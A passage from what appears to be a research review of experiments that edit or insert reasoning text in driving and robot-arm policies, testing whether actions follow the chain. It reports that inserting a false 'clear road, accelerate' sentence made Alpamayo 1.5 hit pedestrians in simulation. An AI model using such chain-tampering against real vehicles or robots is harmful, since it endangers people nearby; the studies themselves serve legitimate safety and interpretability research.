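Shuffling the words made almost no difference on the urban route. The original and shuffled versions of origbrake both shortened the path by about 0.42 m, at a similar share of steps. On the suburban route, the shuffled version kept about three-quarters of the effect. The main text of *VLADriveBench* gives slightly different urban averages, −0.437 m and −0.429 m, which are just as close to each other.

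The shuffle alone doesn't prove that ORION ignores meaning, because the scrambled text still contains "stationary" and "braking", and a policy could react to those words in any order. But repeating "depicts" shortened the path even more. When the researchers matched the number of repetitions to the length of each origbrake answer, the path became 0.818 m shorter on the urban route. "Depicts" has nothing to do with traffic, so this kind of effect doesn't require the words "stationary" and "braking".

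ORION sped up when given commands to stop, which is the clearest evidence. In closed loop with the pedestrian text, it braked on an average of one step per run. With its own chain, it would have braked at 43 of the steps in those runs.

The car, pedestrian and animal texts open with the same description of the scene, and the red-light text changes only the colour of the light. One text then gives the decision to keep speed, and the other three give the decision to stop. If ORION used the decision, the results should differ, but all four texts lengthened the urban path by about 0.2 m.

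Length explains part of ORION's behaviour. Three copies of "depicts" in each answer lengthened the path, ten did almost nothing, and a hundred or more shortened it sharply, although on the urban route 50 copies had less effect than 30. The texts with commands to stop are only about half as long as origbrake, so their shortness may have contributed to the speeding up. But the particular words must matter too, because the car text is about as long as origbrake and also contains a decision to keep speed, yet the two texts moved the path in opposite directions. Changing the general description of the scene often removed origbrake's effect, while changing the list of objects or the driving decision often didn't.

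These results also show that a fair test needs filler of several lengths and kinds. An experimenter who tried only ten copies of "depicts" would have concluded that filler has no effect on ORION, while one who tried only 150 would have found a very large effect.

ORION's written reasoning clearly affects its path, but the effect doesn't follow the text's meaning. A person who edited the text to make ORION stop for a pedestrian could make it drive faster. The researchers call the reasoning "epiphenomenal", which is misleading because the word usually describes something with no effects of its own.

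*VLADriveBench* did not include a paraphrase of origbrake, which would have shown how much the effect depends on the exact wording. The KAIST study only partly fills this gap, because it used recorded scenes from real roads and may have used a different version of ORION.

### Alpamayo and commands to stop

Alpamayo 1.5 changed its plan in the direction the inserted text called for. The researchers inserted one sentence at a time, telling the policy to stop for a pedestrian, stop for a stationary car, or accelerate because the road was clear. They measured the change in the distance the policy planned to cover in 2 seconds, using seven seeds on the urban route and five on the suburban route. They tested Alpamayo R1 with ten seeds.

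| Inserted command | Alpamayo 1.5, urban (m) | Alpamayo 1.5, suburban (m) | Alpamayo R1 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | +0.083 | +0.233 | +0.051 |
| Stop for the pedestrian | −0.346 | −0.334 | −0.043 |
| Stop for the car | −0.391 | −0.328 | −0.066 |

The researchers also report Cohen's d, which is the average change divided by its standard deviation. For Alpamayo 1.5 on the urban route, d was +0.60 for the command to accelerate, −0.98 for the pedestrian and −1.04 for the car. The suburban values were similar.

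In closed loop, the small changes added up. After 5.9 seconds on the urban route, Alpamayo 1.5 had travelled 14.9 m less than normal with the pedestrian text (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 21.9 m) and 20.1 m less with the car text (17.1 to 23.0 m). With the self-splice control, it had travelled 0.6 m less.

The command to accelerate had no clear effect in that test. The vehicle travelled 0.2 m farther, with a confidence interval from −0.6 to +1.1 m. On the suburban route, Alpamayo 1.5 normally got stuck, writing about speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and it finished none of its four trials. With the same command inserted at every step, it finished every time. This suggests that the false obstacles in its text contributed to it getting stuck.

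The researchers did not try scrambled words or filler on Alpamayo, so this experiment alone can't rule out that the model was responding to single words such as "stop". Still, two texts beginning with "Stop" shortened the path and one beginning with "Accelerate" lengthened it, a much more sensible pattern than ORION's. The KAIST results include a filler control for Alpamayo 1.5, but not a scrambled one.

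### How far the Alpamayo results extend

The Alpamayo models had not trained on CARLA's simulated images. The researchers argue that this probably weakened the models' use of vision and made the text more influential, so they treat the effect sizes as upper limits. This is plausible, but they could not test it because licence restrictions kept them from using the kind of data the models had trained on.

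The KAIST researchers did use such data, and Alpamayo 1.5 still responded to content edits, so its sensitivity to meaning is not just a product of the simulator. We can't use their results to check whether the effects in CARLA were too large, because they measured the average distance between whole paths, while *VLADriveBench* measured forward distance at 2 seconds.

*VLADriveBench* tested only commands about speed, and Alpamayo's text may be a much weaker guide to its steering. The KAIST researchers looked at unedited runs in which the text gave a left or right direction. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM, even though most content edits barely moved it. As with ORION in CARLA, a close match between text and motion did not show that the policy was using the text's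 meaning.

Alpamayo R1 moved in the same directions as Alpamayo 1.5, but less. The researchers describe its effects as three to five times weaker, but their tables suggest a wider range, from 1.6 times weaker for the command to accelerate to 8 times weaker for the pedestrian, both on the urban route. The values of d don't show this difference. R1's d for the car text was −1.08, about the same as Alpamayo 1.5's, but the researchers calculated it from the averages for each seed, which vary less than single steps. Alpamayo 1.5's values appear to come from single steps, so the two sets shouldn't be compared.

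*VLADriveBench* attributes Alpamayo 1.5's stronger response to reinforcement learning meant to make its text and actions agree. But the paper also reports that Alpamayo 1.5 has a stronger language model and more training data, and any of the three could be the cause. The KAIST researchers, however, state that the two versions differ only in their final training, with reinforcement learning added in 1.5. If they are right, reinforcement learning is a much more likely cause. Editing the reasoning chains of a single model before and after reinforcement learning would show whether that training is responsible.

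### Telling the car that the road is clear

The last experiment in *VLADriveBench* put real obstacles in the simulated road. At every step, the researchers replaced Alpamayo 1.5's chain with the text about a clear road and a command to accelerate. They ran four seeds for each obstacle. The policy always stopped with its own chain.

| Obstacle | Crashes with the inserted text |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
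| Pedestrian in the centre of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

The researchers conclude that text can override vision when an obstacle is hard to see but not when it dominates the image. The crashes are strong evidence that the text matters for safety, but the evidence for a visual threshold is weaker. Zero crashes in four runs is compatible with a true crash rate as high as 60%. The difference between the pedestrian near the kerb and the car is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03, Fisher's exact test), but the difference between the pedestrian in the centre and the car could be (p = 0.14). A car also differs from a pedestrian in more than size. For example, the training data may have contained many more stopped cars than pedestrians.

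The experiment also lacks a filler control. Inserting the text about a clear road both added a false claim and removed whatever the policy had written about the pedestrian. If the policy brakes only when its own warning is present, a row of dots might cause the same crash. Repeating the four runs with dots, and again with a paraphrase of the policy's own reasoning, would show whether the false claim caused the crashes or losing the warning was enough.

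## Swapping object names in the chain

The simplest content edit for a robot arm is to change the name of the object the policy plans to handle. Trinh and colleagues did this in simulation to DeepThinkVLA's reasoning chains. In the March 2026 version of their paper, they compared seven ways of corrupting a chain across the 40 tasks of the four main LIBERO suites. In the October 2026 revision, they added an experiment in which the instruction and the chain name different objects, and they drew more cautious conclusions.

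The results come from a single policy because there was little choice. The released ECoT model was trained only on the Bridge recordings and completed none of the LIBERO tasks, and a faster variant was not yet public.

### How the swap works

For the LIBERO-Goal task "turn on the stove", DeepThinkVLA normally writes a chain that gives the stove's location, mentions its knob and ends with the next movement. A program then searches the chain for 29 object names from the LIBERO suites. It picks a random replacement for each name it finds and uses it for every mention. In one episode it replaced "stove" with "cream cheese", so the chain ended "Turn the knob on the cream cheese."

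The image, the instruction and the rest of the chain stay the same. The edited chain still gives the location as "right-middle", the stove's location in the original chain. A policy that relied on the location and not the name could still find the stove.

The edited sentence is also strange, because cream cheese has no knob. If the robot fails, the wrong name may have misled it, or the odd text may have disrupted it, as random tokens apparently did when Yin and colleagues inserted them. The March experiments cannot separate these explanations. The October experiment separates them better because it also inserts a chain that makes sense.

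### When the instruction and the chain disagree

Trinh and colleagues ran the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, where only text identifies the goal, under four conditions with 600 episodes each. They applied the same kind of swap to the instruction, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the milk".

| Instruction | Reasoning chain | Success on the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
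| Correct | The policy's own, with object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, the policy wrote its chain from that instruction and completed the original task in 11.5% of episodes. The researchers then kept the wrong instruction but inserted the chain that the policy had written from the correct instruction. Success rose by 47.8 percentage points, to 59.3%.

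This gain is strong evidence that the actions depend on the chain's content. The wrong instruction was identical in both conditions. In both, the policy acted on a complete chain it had written itself, so length and odd wording are unlikely to explain the difference. The goal in the chain changed between conditions. The doubled markers around the inserted chain, described earlier, can't account for the gain.

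Success rose on all ten tasks. If the chain made no difference, each task would be as likely to get worse as to get better, and the chance of ten improvements would be

$$p = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024} \approx 0.0010$$

The exact Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which the researchers had chosen in advance, gives the same result. It counts ten tasks rather than 600 episodes, which is cautious because episodes of the same task are similar. The program swapped the names in each instruction only once per task and seed, so with three seeds the 600 episodes contain at most 30 different wrong instructions.

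### The failed prediction

Before inserting the correct chains, Trinh and colleagues registered a stronger hypothesis, that the chain and not the instruction determines the target object. If so, a correct chain should bring success almost back to normal, whatever the instruction. They predicted that success would fall 5 to 15 points short of the normal rate, but it fell 38.0 points short.

They had also decided beforehand how to interpret the result. A shortfall below 5 points would mean that the chain carries nearly all the information about the target, and one between 5 and 15 points that it carries part of it. A shortfall at least as large as the drop caused by a wrong chain would refute the hypothesis. That drop was 20.8 points and the shortfall was 38.0, so they report the prediction as falsified.

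The two results are compatible. The chain strongly influences the actions, but the instruction also influences them directly. The strength of that direct influence is unclear, because a policy might also perform badly when its context contains two contradictory texts. To separate these explanations, Trinh and colleagues suggest changing the instruction without contradicting the chain, for example by using a synonym.

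Performance fell by 38.0 points with a wrong instruction and a correct chain, and by 20.8 points with a wrong chain and a correct instruction. This difference does not establish that the instruction matters more than the chain. The researchers had calculated that ten tasks gave this comparison a statistical power of 39%, so they decided before the run not to test it. The two edits also differed in strength, because a wrong instruction stayed the same throughout an episode, while the wrong names in a chain could change between queries.

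### Differences between the tasks

The gain from a correct chain ranged from 10.0 to 86.7 points. The table lists each task's success rate in percent and the gain in points.

| Task | Gain from the correct chain | Both texts correct | Both texts wrong | Wrong instruction, correct chain | Wrong chain only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the stove | 86.7 | 100.0 | 3.3 | 90.0 | 60.0 |
| Open the top drawer and place the bowl in it | 75.0 | 96.7 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
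| Place the bowl on the cabinet | 71.7 | 96.7 | 0.0 | 71.7 | 98.3 |
| Place the cream cheese in the bowl | 63.3 | 98.3 | 30.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Open the cabinet's middle drawer | 51.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 51.7 | 71.7 |
| Push the plate in front of the stove | 51.7 | 98.3 | 10.0 | 61.7 | 86.7 |
| Place the wine bottle on the cabinet | 30.0 | 93.3 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 |
| Place the bowl on the stove | 20.0 | 98.3 | 13.3 | 33.3 | 83.3 |
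| Place the bowl on the plate | 18.3 | 100.0 | 48.3 | 66.7 | 78.3 |
| Place the wine bottle on the rack | 10.0 | 91.7 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 53.3 |

No single number describes how much DeepThinkVLA relies on its chain, even within one scene, because two tasks gave nearly opposite results. When the task was putting the bowl on the cabinet, a wrong chain did not lower success if the instruction was correct, but a correct chain raised success from zero to 71.7% if the instruction was wrong. When the task was putting the wine bottle on the rack, a wrong chain lowered success by about 38 points if the instruction was correct, and a correct chain raised it by only 10 points if the instruction was wrong.

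A possible explanation is that the policy follows whichever text fits the scene. Most of the 29 names refer to objects that LIBERO-Goal doesn't contain. If the chain mentions a moka pot and there isn't one, the policy may follow the instruction instead, and if the instruction mentions the moka pot, it may follow the chain. It would then fail mostly when the wrong name refers to something on the table. Trinh and colleagues leave this open, but propose testing it by comparing the gain for replacement names whose objects are in the scene with the gain for those whose objects are not.

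The first five stove episodes hint that the effect of a swapped name depends on whether the named object is in the scene. The researchers rendered these episodes with a correct instruction and a wrong chain, replacing "stove" with a different name each time. The robot succeeded when the replacement was the basket, the moka pot or the milk, none of which is in the scene. It failed when the chain named the cream cheese, once as "cream cheese" and once as "cream cheese box". Both times the arm went for the cream cheese, and in one episode it never touched the stove's knob before the 300-step limit.

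Five episodes are too few to establish a pattern. If two of the five had failed at random, there would have been a one in ten chance of it being these two. The task with the bowl and the cabinet also fits the pattern poorly. Its chain presumably mentions both objects, so the program must often have replaced at least one of them with something on the table, but success didn't fall at all.

### What the success rates leave out

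Trinh and colleagues scored only the original task. When a wrong chain led to failure, the arm may have gone to the object named in the chain, or it may have hesitated or missed its grasp. Only going to the named object would show that the arm followed the text. They propose also scoring the swapped task wherever the scene makes it possible.

Inserting a correct chain also both removes the wrong text and supplies the right one. Separating these effects would require pairing the wrong instruction with an empty chain. This matters most for the stove, where the gain was largest. The swap doesn't change verbs, and the stove is the only object the robot has to turn on in any of the ten tasks. "Turn on the milk" therefore still identifies the task, and the policy might have inferred the task from it once the wrong chain was gone. An instruction such as "put the milk on the basket" reveals much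 less.

In either case, the robot's actions depended on the chain, because a wrong chain can only do harm by changing them. Testing DeepThinkVLA with an empty chain would show whether correct text helps its performance more than incorrect text hurts it.

The experiment with conflicting texts also covers only LIBERO-Goal. The researchers inserted correct chains in the other three suites too, but they don't report those results because they had rebuilt their software since the earlier runs. A rule they had set in advance barred comparisons between the old and new versions, and they had repeated the other conditions in the new version only for LIBERO-Goal.

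### The cost in each suite

The March experiments, in the older software, cover all four suites. With a correct instruction, swapping the names in the chain lowered performance by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal, 6.2 on LIBERO-Spatial, 4.7 on LIBERO-Long and 3.2 on LIBERO-Object. The average drop was 8.3 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 12.2).

LIBERO-Goal was the most sensitive to the swap, as expected given its dependence on language. The 3.2-point change on LIBERO-Object is within the 4 points that Trinh and colleagues treat as negligible.

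But text can affect a policy that could succeed without it. When the researchers swapped names in the instruction and let DeepThinkVLA write its own chain, success on LIBERO-Object fell by 22.3 points, even though Lian and colleagues' image-only policy had solved nearly all of that suite. The same edit did not lower OpenVLA-OFT's success there. OpenVLA-OFT writes no reasoning.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that reasoning made the problem worse, because a wrong instruction leads to a wrong chain and both then push the arm toward the wrong object. This is plausible, but the two policies differ in many other ways. For example, with correct instructions, OpenVLA-OFT completed 41.2% of LIBERO-Goal episodes, compared with DeepThinkVLA's 96.7%.

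The researchers also report that LIBERO-Goal episodes averaged 159 steps with a swapped chain and 117 without, and they interpret the increase as hesitation even in successful episodes. But failed episodes run to the 300-step limit, so failures could explain most of the increase. If the averages include failures, successful episodes took about 118 steps with a swapped chain and 111 without.

### The six other edits

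In March, Trinh and colleagues tested six more edits on the same 40 tasks. The table lists all seven with their effects on success.

| Edit to the chain | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Swap the object names | −8.3 pp on average, −19.3 pp on LIBERO-Goal |
| Replace a growing share of the tokens with random ones, up to all of them | −5.3 pp on average at 100%, −16.5 pp on LIBERO-Goal |
| Replace half the tokens with random ones | Within 1 pp on average, −4.4 pp on LIBERO-Goal |
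| Reverse direction words, such as "left" and "right" | Within 2.5 pp |
| Have a large language model write a plausible but wrong chain | −0.5 pp on average |
| Pad the chain with filler | Within 2 pp |
| Shuffle the order of the sentences | Within 2 pp |

They concluded that the policy relies on object names and makes little use of sentence order or direction words. The result for sentence order fits this conclusion, because shuffling the sentences doesn't remove any names. The result for direction words is harder to interpret. In the sample chain, these words mostly describe where objects are, which the policy can get from the image. Reversing a word might also change the arm's path without causing a failure, and success rates wouldn't reflect that.

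Success on LIBERO-Goal fell steadily from 96.7% to 95.3%, 92.3%, 86.0% and 80.2% as the share of random tokens rose in steps of 25 percentage points. Trinh and colleagues suggest that random tokens do harm by destroying object names. But the same policy did almost as well as usual on LIBERO-Goal when Yin and colleagues gave it an empty chain, so it evidently doesn't need names in the chain when the instruction is correct. A wrong name can mislead the policy, and random tokens probably disturb it in some other way.

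The padding result could help to settle this, but the two versions of the paper describe the edit differently. According to the March version, filler replaced the entire chain, which would mean the policy did equally well with no names. According to the October version, the program added filler after the chain and left the names in place, so the result would not be evidence about the names.

The chains from the large language model gave the most puzzling result. Trinh and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct the original chain and the robot's instruction, and asked it to reverse directions, refer to the wrong target objects and suggest bad ways to approach them, while keeping the chain plausible. These chains barely hurt the robot's performance. The researchers attribute this to plausible chains still mentioning objects in the scene. Yet in the five rendered stove episodes, the arm went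 wrong only when the chain named an object that was in the scene. The language model may often have left the real target in the text. Counting how many of its chains changed the target would show whether it had.

According to the October version, the researchers chose the object swap for the experiment with conflicting texts because they needed an edit that changes which object a text names and works equally well on an instruction and a chain. Shuffling sentences, for example, can't change a one-sentence instruction, and random tokens would destroy it.

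### Human corrections to ECoT

Human corrections to ECoT's chains also supplied correct text to a failing policy. The 48-point gain in Zawalski and colleagues' experiment, from 32% to 80%, happens to match the gain on LIBERO-Goal but measures something different.

The person correcting ECoT could watch the robot and add information that the policy had missed. On LIBERO-Goal, the inserted chain contained only what DeepThinkVLA could write from the image and the correct instruction. The ECoT gain therefore reflects both the information the person added and the policy's ability to act on it. To isolate the effect of the correction's content, an experimenter could ask ChatGPT to rewrite the chain after an unhelpful remark such as "keep going" and compare the success rates.

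One advantage of the correction experiment is that Zawalski and colleagues used a physical WidowX arm, while all of Trinh and colleagues' results come from a simulator.

### Chains written for another instruction

In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) paired whole chains with the wrong instructions instead of editing names. At every step, they had a policy write its chain for one instruction, such as "pick apple", then changed the instruction to "pick knife" before the policy computed its actions. Each scene contained both objects, and the researchers scored both tasks to tell whether the robot had followed the chain, followed the instruction or failed at both.

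GraspVLA, a policy for picking up objects, followed the chain completely when it conflicted with the instruction. It completed the chain's task in 94.20% of trials, the same as its normal success rate, and never completed the instruction's task. When the researchers masked the instruction and left only the chain and the image, it succeeded in 92.60% of trials.

This is a much clearer result than DeepThinkVLA's 59.3% with a wrong instruction and a correct chain. The unchanged success rate also suggests that inserting a chain did no harm in itself. But GraspVLA's chain consists of boxes around the target object and a pose for the gripper, rather than prose, so it gives the arm nearly everything it needs for a grasp. Every task was also to pick something up, so the instruction added no information once the chain had identified the object.

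Huang and colleagues also measured which task the robot's path resembled more. If T is the path the robot took, C the path for the chain's task and I the path for the instruction's task, the score is

$$\text{Score} = \frac{\mathrm{sim}(T, C) - \mathrm{sim}(T, I)}{\mathrm{sim}(T, C) + \mathrm{sim}(T, I)}$$

Similarity (sim) ranges from 0 to 1, so the score ranges from −1, when a path matches only the instruction, to 1, when it matches only the chain. GraspVLA averaged 0.53. A single path with that score would be about three times as similar to the chain's path as to the instruction's.

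Two other policies, MolmoAct and InstructVLA, scored close to zero. MolmoAct's chain includes a path traced on the image, while InstructVLA's is a list of subtasks in words. The researchers conclude that the chain and the instruction have roughly equal influence on these policies. But a robot that followed neither could also score near zero, and success did fall when the chain and instruction conflicted. InstructVLA is the closer match for DeepThinkVLA because both chains are in words and only partly control the robot's actions.

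### Transplanted reasoning in a text agent

Researchers can run the same test on language-model agents, without cameras or motors. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid described in text. The model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step it wrote its reasoning, then moved left, right, up or down.

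The researchers paired the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move. They cut the transplanted reasoning at about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length and made the model choose a move immediately. Across 396 mismatched pairs, the model gave the transplanted reasoning's move an average probability of 0.598 to 0.673, depending on the cut. It gave the prompt's original move 0.129 to 0.165.

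The result from the early cut warrants some caution. In ordinary runs, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.35 over the first tenth of its reasoning, so a value near 0.6 after a transplanted tenth is surprisingly high. The choice of pairs may have contributed, because the model tended to favour some moves before writing anything.

In the control for the late cut, where the prompt and the reasoning agreed, the model chose the reasoning's move 98.5% of the time, compared with 68.9% when they conflicted. Given a correct chain, DeepThinkVLA succeeded 97.3% of the time when the instruction agreed with the chain and 59.3% when it didn't. In both experiments, the models usually followed the reasoning, but the original input still had some influence.

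Okcu and colleagues also added a single sentence to the model's own reasoning, claiming that its second choice of move was correct. This always changed the model's choice when it gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and did so 62.5% of the time when the probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence of similar form, which named no move, changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases, so most of the effect must have come from what the added sentence claimed. The object swap in DeepThinkVLA's chains has no equivalent control. One such control would be to replace "stove" with "cooker", which would change the name just as often but leave the target the same.

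## Changing grasp claims, positions and paths

A robot's reasoning chain also describes what the gripper is holding, which movement comes next and where things are. Karnik and colleagues inverted such statements in DeepThinkVLA's chains and found no clear effect on task success, even when they changed which object the chain identified. This is hard to reconcile with the drops Trinh and colleagues measured when they swapped object names in the same policy.

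Karnik and colleagues asked whether correcting the text a robot produces as it runs could make the robot safer. They separate two requirements. Correctability means that a monitor can detect wrong reasoning and improve it. Actionability means that the improved reasoning changes the robot's behaviour in the intended direction. A policy can be correctable without being actionable.

### Inverting DeepThinkVLA's claims

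The researchers tested actionability by running DeepThinkVLA, after it had completed reinforcement learning, on LIBERO-Plus with altered textures and lighting and extra objects. They used LIBERO-Plus because the policy almost always succeeds on the standard LIBERO tasks. Every condition used the same 100 episodes.

They inverted one kind of claim at a time and left the rest of the chain alone. For example, they changed "is now holding" to "is now not holding", and "grasp" to "release". In other conditions they used a corrected chain, gibberish or no chain. The table shows how often the robot succeeded, how much its approach to the target object changed, and how often its gripper commands differed from those in the original run. A negative approach value means the gripper came closer to the target.

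| Chain | Success | Change in success, pp (95% CI) | Change in approach (mm) | Chunks with a different gripper command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% | – | – | – |
| Corrected | 89% | +3 (−2 to 8) | −0.6 | 19.1% |
| Grasp state inverted | 87% | +1 (−4 to 6) | −1.3 | 26.7% |
| Object identity inverted | 87% | +1 (−5 to 7) | −0.5 | 25.8% |
| Spatial claims inverted | 88% | +2 (−3 to 8) | +0.4 | 24.2% |
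| Action choice inverted | 91% | +5 (0 to 10) | −0.1 | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | +4 (−1 to 9) | −0.9 | 22.2% |
| No chain | 91% | +5 (0 to 10) | 0.0 | 18.6% |

The action-choice result is the most informative. DeepThinkVLA still succeeded 91% of the time when "release" replaced "grasp", whereas a policy that opened its gripper in response could hardly have picked anything up. It succeeded no more often with corrected chains than with gibberish. It also did well with no chain, as it had when Yin and colleagues masked its text. Karnik and colleagues estimate that, with only 100 episodes, the experiment could miss an effect of up to about 10 points in either direction.

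The gripper commands did change, in 18.6% to 26.7% of the edited chunks. Karnik and colleagues conclude that the actions depend on the text but don't follow its meaning. However, small shifts in timing could produce much of this difference, because each run continues from wherever its own actions have taken the arm. Suppose an episode takes 12 chunks, and the edited run closes and later opens the gripper one chunk behind the original run. The commands would then differ in 2 of 12 chunks, or 17%, even though the robot did the same thing. A self-splice run, which the researchers did not include, would show how much disagreement the splicing itself causes.

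The edits are also hard to compare with one another on this measure because they affected different chunks. For example, claims about holding an object may be most common around when the gripper closes or opens, which is when a short delay is most likely to change the command.

Inverting one claim can also weaken the test by making the chain contradict itself. In one of the paper's examples, DeepThinkVLA wrongly wrote that it was grasping the cream cheese and that the next step was to place it in the bowl. If an experimenter inverted only the claim about grasping, the policy could still follow the next step. The researchers' corrected chain avoids this problem because it describes the arm as approaching the cream cheese and gives picking it up as the next step. The action chunk still barely changed with this correction.

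### When the gripper should stay still

Karnik and colleagues also checked whether the gripper followed the policy's unedited text. They searched the chains for words about grasping and releasing, and found a stated intention in 81.12% of them. For a grasp, they compared the gap between the fingers before the chain with the narrowest gap during the next chunk, and for a release, they compared it with the widest. A change of more than 2 mm counted as following the intention if it was in the stated direction and as contradicting it if it was in the opposite direction.

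By this measure, the gripper followed 9.0% of the intentions and contradicted 14.9%. In the other 76.1%, it did not move by more than 2 mm. That last figure is not a failure rate, because staying still is often the right response:

| Gripper before the chunk | Stated intention | Sensible response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, far from the bowl | Grasp the bowl | Stay open and keep moving | No movement |
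| Open, around the bowl | Grasp the bowl | Close | Followed |
| Closed on the bowl | Grasp the bowl | Stay closed | No movement |
| Closed on the bowl, far from the plate | Release the bowl on the plate | Stay closed and keep moving | No movement |
| Closed on the bowl, above the plate | Release the bowl on the plate | Open | Followed |
| Open and empty | Release the bowl | Stay open | No movement |

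DeepThinkVLA's ten-step chunks also last only about half a second, since LIBERO robots typically take 20 steps per second, according to Lee and colleagues. If the arm needs four chunks to reach and grasp a bowl, the policy can reasonably write "grasp the bowl" for each one, but the fingers should close only in the last. A policy that followed its text perfectly would then score 25% followed and 75% no movement.

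The contradictions are harder to explain. When the policy wrote that it would release something, the gripper closed in 23.7% of chunks and opened in 8.7%. Timing may account for some of these cases. A chunk contradicts a release only if the gripper's widest opening during the chunk is more than 2 mm narrower than at the start, so the fingers must begin closing almost at once. They may often have been closing already when the policy wrote its chain. A keyword search could also pick up a release planned for later, as in "grasp the bowl, then release it on the plate".

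A better score would count only the chunks in which the gripper should change, or compare the written gripper state with the actual one. Lee and colleagues made this comparison for CoTinyVLA, which writes whether its gripper is open, closed or partly closed. The text matched the measured finger positions in 82.7% of 1,552 chunks. The match rate was 97.6% when the gripper was open and 82.4% when it was closed, but only 29.7% when the fingers were partly closed and still moving.

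Even perfect agreement would not show that the text controls the fingers, because CoTinyVLA receives the finger positions as an input and can describe them without using the description to act. The model also relies on the wrist camera. Blacking it out lowered agreement on the Spatial suite from 90.9% to 31.9%. To test whether the field affects the action, an experimenter could change "OPEN" to "CLOSED" just before the gripper reaches an object and check whether the fingers close too early.

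### Steering the text toward correct claims

Karnik and colleagues also tried changing the text while the policy was still writing it. Their method, TRUST, uses a separate model to estimate, from the images and the text so far, whether the finished chain will be correct. They trained this model on chains that a vision-language model had judged correct or incorrect. When the estimated probability falls below a threshold, TRUST changes the odds of the policy's ten likeliest next tokens:

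$$\pi_{\text{TRUST}}(w \mid s) \propto \pi(w \mid s)\; e^{\beta\,(g(s, w) - \bar{g})}$$

Here s stands for the images and the text so far, and π(w | s) is the policy's probability for token w. The score g(s, w) is the model's estimate of the log-odds that the chain will be correct if w comes next, and ḡ is the average score of the ten tokens. The constant β sets the strength of the steering. For DeepThinkVLA, β was 10, so a score 0.1 above the average multiplied a token's weight by about 2.7.

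Steering raised the share of correct claims in DeepThinkVLA's text from 69.3% to 90.2% for what the gripper was holding, and from 68.8% to 85.9% for the next action. But across 1,509 LIBERO-Plus episodes, the success rate went from 78.86% to 78.26%. Steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. From these counts, the 95% confidence interval for the change is about −2.2 to +1.0 points, much narrower than the intervals from the 100-episode experiment. Any average benefit from more accurate grasp and action claims must therefore have been small.

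The gripper's movements matched the text more often after steering. The gripper followed 14.0% of stated intentions, up from 9.0%, and contradicted 10.4%, down from 14.9%. But it moved about as often as before (24.4% of cases, compared with 23.9%). More accurate text would match its movements more often even if the text had no effect on them, so this change is poor evidence of actionability.

Steering worked better on Alpamayo 1.5, raising the share of correct chains from 75.9% to 90.0%. Karnik and colleagues then tested the policy on 888 driving clips in a simulator. They looked separately at 300 difficult clips, in which the unsteered car had strayed more than 30 m from the recorded route. With steering, the number of braking statements on these clips rose from 2,701 to 6,066. The amount by which the car exceeded the recorded speed fell from an average of 2.57 m/s to 2.27 m/s, and the collision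 rate fell from 15.33% (46 clips) to 10.67% (32 clips).

The total drop in speed after braking statements also grew, from 8.4 to 24.0 m/s, mostly because there were more statements. The average drop per statement grew by only about 27%.

This is weaker evidence than a paired splice provides, because steering changes many chains in the same drive, and the images change with the car's speed. TRUST's model also receives the images, so it will tend to favour braking statements where there is something to brake for, and the car might have slowed anyway. The paired comparisons in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* avoid these problems.

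If driving varies from run to run, the car will tend to do better the next time on clips selected because it did badly, even without steering. Choosing the best of four ordinary chains cut the maximum distance from the recorded route almost as much as TRUST did, but left the collision rate at 15.33%. So selection alone probably doesn't explain why collisions fell with TRUST on the difficult clips. On the other 588 clips, however, collisions rose from 98 to 104. Across all 888 clips they fell only from 144 to 136, which was not statistically significant.

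In the paper's one paired example, Alpamayo 1.5 approached a yellow left-turn arrow but wrote that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers substituted text about stopping for the arrow, the predicted path slowed toward a stop, and its average distance from the recorded path fell from 8.83 m to 2.02 m, using the best of six samples each time. This example, together with the commands that other researchers inserted directly into Alpamayo's chains, makes it plausible that the steered text helped to slow the car.

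### Two results from the same policy

Most findings of the two DeepThinkVLA studies are compatible. Karnik and colleagues always gave the policy a correct instruction, which is usually enough for it to complete a task. Trinh and colleagues measured a 47.8-point gain from giving the policy a correct chain when its instruction was wrong. Their findings conflict when the instruction is correct but the chain identifies the wrong object.

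| | Object-name swap | Object-identity inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Released version, training stage not stated | After reinforcement learning |
| Benchmark | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
| Suites | Reported separately | Pooled, mix of the 100 episodes not stated |
| Edit | Every listed object name, at every query | Claims about object identity, where present |
| Episodes | 600 per condition on LIBERO-Goal | 100 per condition |
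| Effect on success | −20.8 pp on LIBERO-Goal; −8.3 pp on average across suites in earlier runs | +1 pp (−5 to 7) |

The smaller experiment's lower statistical power does not by itself settle the conflict. An average drop of 8.3 points is within the general limit of roughly 10 points that Karnik and colleagues give, but outside the interval for their object-identity edit, which extends down only to −5. The 8.3-point estimate is also uncertain, with an interval from 4.8 to 12.2. The two results differ by 9.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 16 if they are treated as independent.

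An unusual mix of suites could explain the difference only if it was extreme. The average drop from swapping names was 4.7 points on the three suites other than LIBERO-Goal, and 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal. If a fraction f of the 100 episodes came from LIBERO-Goal, the expected drop would be

$$19.3f + 4.7(1 - f) = 4.7 + 14.6f$$

This stays within the interval only if f is at most about 0.02, or two episodes. In the larger steering experiment, 390 of the 1,509 episodes came from LIBERO-Goal, so a random sample of 100 would have included about 26 of them.

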